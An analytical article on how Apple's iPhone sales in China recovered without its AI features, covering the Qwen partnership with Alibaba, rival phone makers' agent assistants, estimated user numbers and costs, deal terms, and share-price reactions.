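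To explain the fall in the summer of 2025, Cook pointed to the delayed Chinese launch of an iPhone that works only with an eSIM, a built-in digital SIM card, according to Capital Brief's *Apple shares swing as record sales, earnings beat offset by China miss*.

Then sales recovered while the features were still missing. Song noted in *Apple posts record quarter as Greater China sales rebound* that the 38 percent rise at the end of 2025 was the fastest in several years. Oreskovic (2026), in *Apple’s blowout Q1 results are a reminder of what makes the company*, described Apple as floundering in AI that same quarter.

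Regional revenue figures are even stronger evidence against the claim. In the year to September 2026, Apple's revenue rose 28 percent in Greater China, 15 percent in Europe and 11 percent in the Americas. If the features were a strong reason to buy an iPhone, revenue should have grown faster in the regions that had them.

The Greater China total includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Apple offered the features. But John Ternus, who succeeded Cook as chief executive in September, said that a record number of iPhone owners in mainland China had upgraded during the year, according to *Apple's China revenue jumps 21% to record high, but falls short* (Ma and Wang, 2026).

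Apple might have grown even faster with the features, and people who upgrade from one iPhone to another are the customers least likely to leave for Huawei, so Apple may still have lost some sales. But the figures contradict the stronger claim that Apple couldn't grow in China without AI.

### What else explains the growth

Apple and its largest rivals ship similar numbers of phones in mainland China. The research firm Canalys estimated that Apple shipped 42.9 million iPhones there in 2024, 17 percent fewer than the year before, which put it third behind Vivo (49.3 million phones) and Huawei (46.0 million). Another firm, IDC, put Huawei first in 2025 with about 46.7 million and Apple second with about 46.2 million. The firms count differently, so their totals for Apple can't be reliably compared, but neither estimate shows customers abandoning the iPhone.

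In the autumn of 2025, the standard iPhone 17 offered twice the storage of its predecessor in China for the same price, 5,999 yuan. This qualified it for a government subsidy of up to 500 yuan on phones costing no more than 6,000 yuan. The subsidy can't explain Apple's recovery by itself, because it didn't cover the Pro models and was also available during most of Apple's weak months in 2025.

Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026) reports four consecutive quarters of roughly 20 percent growth worldwide and Apple's best iPhone year in every region. China's growth was therefore part of a wider rise, though it was faster than in other regions.

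Apple's growth in China came mostly from selling more phones rather than from higher prices. In the second quarter its shipments there rose 24.4 percent, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*, and revenue rose 22 percent. Apple hadn't raised iPhone prices by the end of July, according to the Associated Press (2026). S&P Global (2026) did attribute part of the worldwide growth in early 2026 to people choosing more expensive models, and noted that Apple shipped fewer phones than analysts had expected. A stronger renminbi also raised the dollar figures somewhat.

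By the autumn, Apple was gaining from its rivals' troubles. Memory chips had become much more expensive, and Chinese phone makers cut production and concentrated on their more profitable models. Counterpoint Research estimated that smartphone shipments in China fell 10 percent in the third quarter, to a 14-year low. It also found that the iPhone 18 Pro models sold 29 percent more in their first three weeks in China than the previous Pro models had, compared with 3.1 percent more worldwide. Ma and Wang reported that Counterpoint credited better supply and price rises on competing Chinese phones. Most of those sales fall in the next quarter's accounts, because the July to September quarter included only about a week of them, according to 金融界's *苹果新CEO首份财报* (2026).

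That quarter still disappointed investors. TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026) reports that analysts had expected $18.75 billion from Greater China, about $1.2 billion more than Apple reported. The AI features had also been missing in the three previous quarters, when sales were higher and grew faster, so their absence doesn't readily explain the shortfall. Six Colors reported that Apple was also struggling to make enough products to meet demand.

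Apple probably has less to recover than people think. The launch could still increase sales, because only recent iPhones can run the features, which gives owners of older ones a reason to upgrade. Apple's sales in Greater China were about $82 billion in the last fiscal year, so a 1 percent increase would add about $820 million a year.

Apple also saves money by leaving the hard questions to Alibaba. Outside China, it has to pay for the servers behind Siri AI, a cost that its finance chief expects to affect profit margins. But those servers also help Apple sell iCloud+ subscriptions, which include a larger daily allowance of cloud AI features. Apple can't offer subscribers a larger Qwen allowance unless Alibaba agrees.

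### What a buyer gives up by choosing an iPhone

Chinese phone makers have spent the past two years turning their assistants into agents, programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Honor's assistant works through long sequences of steps. Huawei's assistant, Xiaoyi, can call on specialized agents supplied by outside companies. OPPO's can save and organize whatever is on the screen, and Xiaomi's controls the company's household appliances and cars.

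ByteDance went furthest in December 2025, when it and ZTE sold a Nubia phone with a preview of an assistant based on Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. The assistant could look at the screen and tap through other companies' apps, for example to compare prices across several shops. But owners soon had trouble using the assistant with WeChat and with Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay, and ByteDance restricted what it could do in banking apps and games. An agent like this needs the consent of the companies whose apps it operates, and some of those companies compete with ByteDance.

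iPhone buyers give up this kind of help, since Siri in the first Chinese release can't work across apps. They can still use Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek, which all have iPhone apps, and this may be the main reason the missing features did Apple so little harm. The Qwen app can also do some things that the announced Siri link can't. In January 2026 Alibaba connected the app to its shopping, payment, travel and map services, so a user can order a meal without leaving the conversation.

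For most buyers, the difference is therefore in convenience and in how much they trust an assistant to act for them. The difference could grow quickly if app makers and phone makers reach agreements.

### How many people Qwen could reach

Alibaba wants users because it started late in consumer chatbots. It relaunched the Qwen app in November 2025 and announced in January 2026 that it had passed 100 million monthly users. Doubao had passed 100 million *daily* users by the end of December. That put it far ahead of Qwen, because a daily count leaves out monthly users who didn't open the app that day.

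Alibaba then budgeted 3 billion yuan (about $430 million) for a Lunar New Year promotion of the Qwen app that included free drinks. Being available through Siri could bring Qwen users whom such promotions don't reach, or who stop using the app after claiming a reward.

Neither company has said how many iPhones in China can run the features. The oldest that can are the two 15 Pro models, so shipments since late 2023 allow a rough estimate for mainland China. The totals below are rounded to fit the published estimates, and the eligible shares are guesses:

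- October 2023 to September 2024: 43 million iPhones, half of them eligible, makes about 21 million.
- October 2024 to September 2025: 44 million, 80 percent eligible, makes about 35 million.
- October 2025 to September 2026: 54 million, 90 percent eligible, makes about 49 million.
- October and November 2026: 12 million, nearly all eligible, makes about 11 million.

That adds up to about 116 million. If 15 percent of them have since broken, fallen out of use or left the country, about 100 million remain.

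Far fewer people will use Qwen through them, because users have to install the update, turn on Apple Intelligence, turn on Qwen and sign in. The next table shows three cases, with invented but plausible rates. The last three rows estimate what the requests would cost Alibaba.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible iPhones | 80 million | 100 million | 120 million |
| Share with Apple Intelligence turned on | 40% | 60% | 80% |
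| Share of those using Qwen | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| People using Qwen through an iPhone | 5 million | 18 million | 48 million |
| Requests per person per day | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cost per request | 0.05 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Cost per year | $0.9 million | $13 million | $440 million |

The middle case would be a useful addition to an app with more than 100 million monthly users, but it wouldn't change Qwen's position against Doubao. Some of the 18 million would already use Qwen. Others would sign in with an Apple Account and never open the app, so Alibaba would answer their questions without gaining much of a relationship with them. If Siri's answers remain shorter and worse than the app's, as they were in the first test version, that might push some people towards the app or put them off Qwen.

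Prestige may be worth more, because Alibaba also sells AI to businesses through its cloud division. Companies choosing a supplier will notice that Apple tested several and picked Qwen. This benefit is also the hardest to measure. The Pentagon's listing is making Alibaba's name less of an advantage in the United States, so the companies most impressed are likely to be in China and in countries less concerned with Washington's views.

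### Who pays whom

No payment terms are public. Earlier deals of Apple's offer some guidance, and they point in different directions:

- **ChatGPT:** Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that Apple and OpenAI weren't paying each other. Apple considered access to its customers to be worth at least as much as money.
- **Google Search:** Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the standard search engine in its Safari browser, according to documents from an American antitrust case. Google earns the money back from advertising.
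- **Gemini:** Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for the technology behind the new Siri.
- **Ernie:** Apple was reportedly paying Baidu in 2024 to use and adapt its model.

Since Qwen fills the role that ChatGPT has elsewhere, the most likely arrangement is that neither company pays the other, at least for the link to Siri. Alibaba also reportedly helped Apple train a separate Chinese model. That looks more like a service Apple would pay for, and the companies could have a separate contract for it.

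Alibaba could afford to answer the requests for free. For a short question with some background, the model might read 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and write 500. At an assumed cost of $0.25 per million tokens read and $1.50 per million written, that request would cost 0.1 cents. Photos and long documents cost more, so the high case uses 0.5 cents per request.

Even in the high case, which assumes that 48 million people ask Qwen five questions a day, Alibaba would spend about as much as it budgeted for its holiday promotion. In the middle case, it would spend less than a dollar per user per year. The requests would also increase the use of Alibaba's data centres, but they would add expense without revenue unless Apple or the users paid.

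### What the share prices show

The reported moves in Alibaba's share price are smaller and less comparable than they appeared in headlines, partly because they come from different exchanges and times of day. News stories often treated a jump in the shares as a measure of what the deal was worth.

| Date | Shares | Move | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | Alibaba, Hong Kong | +7.8%, to HK$113.10 | During trading |
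| 15 July 2026 | Alibaba, New York | About +4% | Before the market opened |
| 2 November 2026 | Apple, New York | −1.83%, to $338.32 | At the close |

The February figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by MacDailyNews, and followed the first report that Apple had chosen Alibaba. The July figure followed the regulator's approval. TNW gives that day's rise as 3.7 percent, rounded to 4 in its headline. The companies announced the Qwen integration on a Saturday, so investors could not react in the market until Monday 2 November.

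The February rise added roughly $20 billion to Alibaba's market value, far more than any plausible profit from answering iPhone users' questions. Investors were probably revising their view of Alibaba as an AI company, when DeepSeek's success had made them enthusiastic about Chinese AI. The smaller move in July also makes sense, because investors had by then known about the partnership for 17 months and learned only that the regulator had cleared Apple's service.

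The fall in Apple's share price in November is almost useless as evidence of what investors thought of Qwen. It removed about $90 billion from the company's value, more than Apple's annual sales in Greater China, on a day when investors were waiting for its quarterly results. After the results came out, the shares were up 0.47 percent in after-hours trading when 凤凰网 reported on them, but down more than 4 percent by the time of a later 金融界 report.
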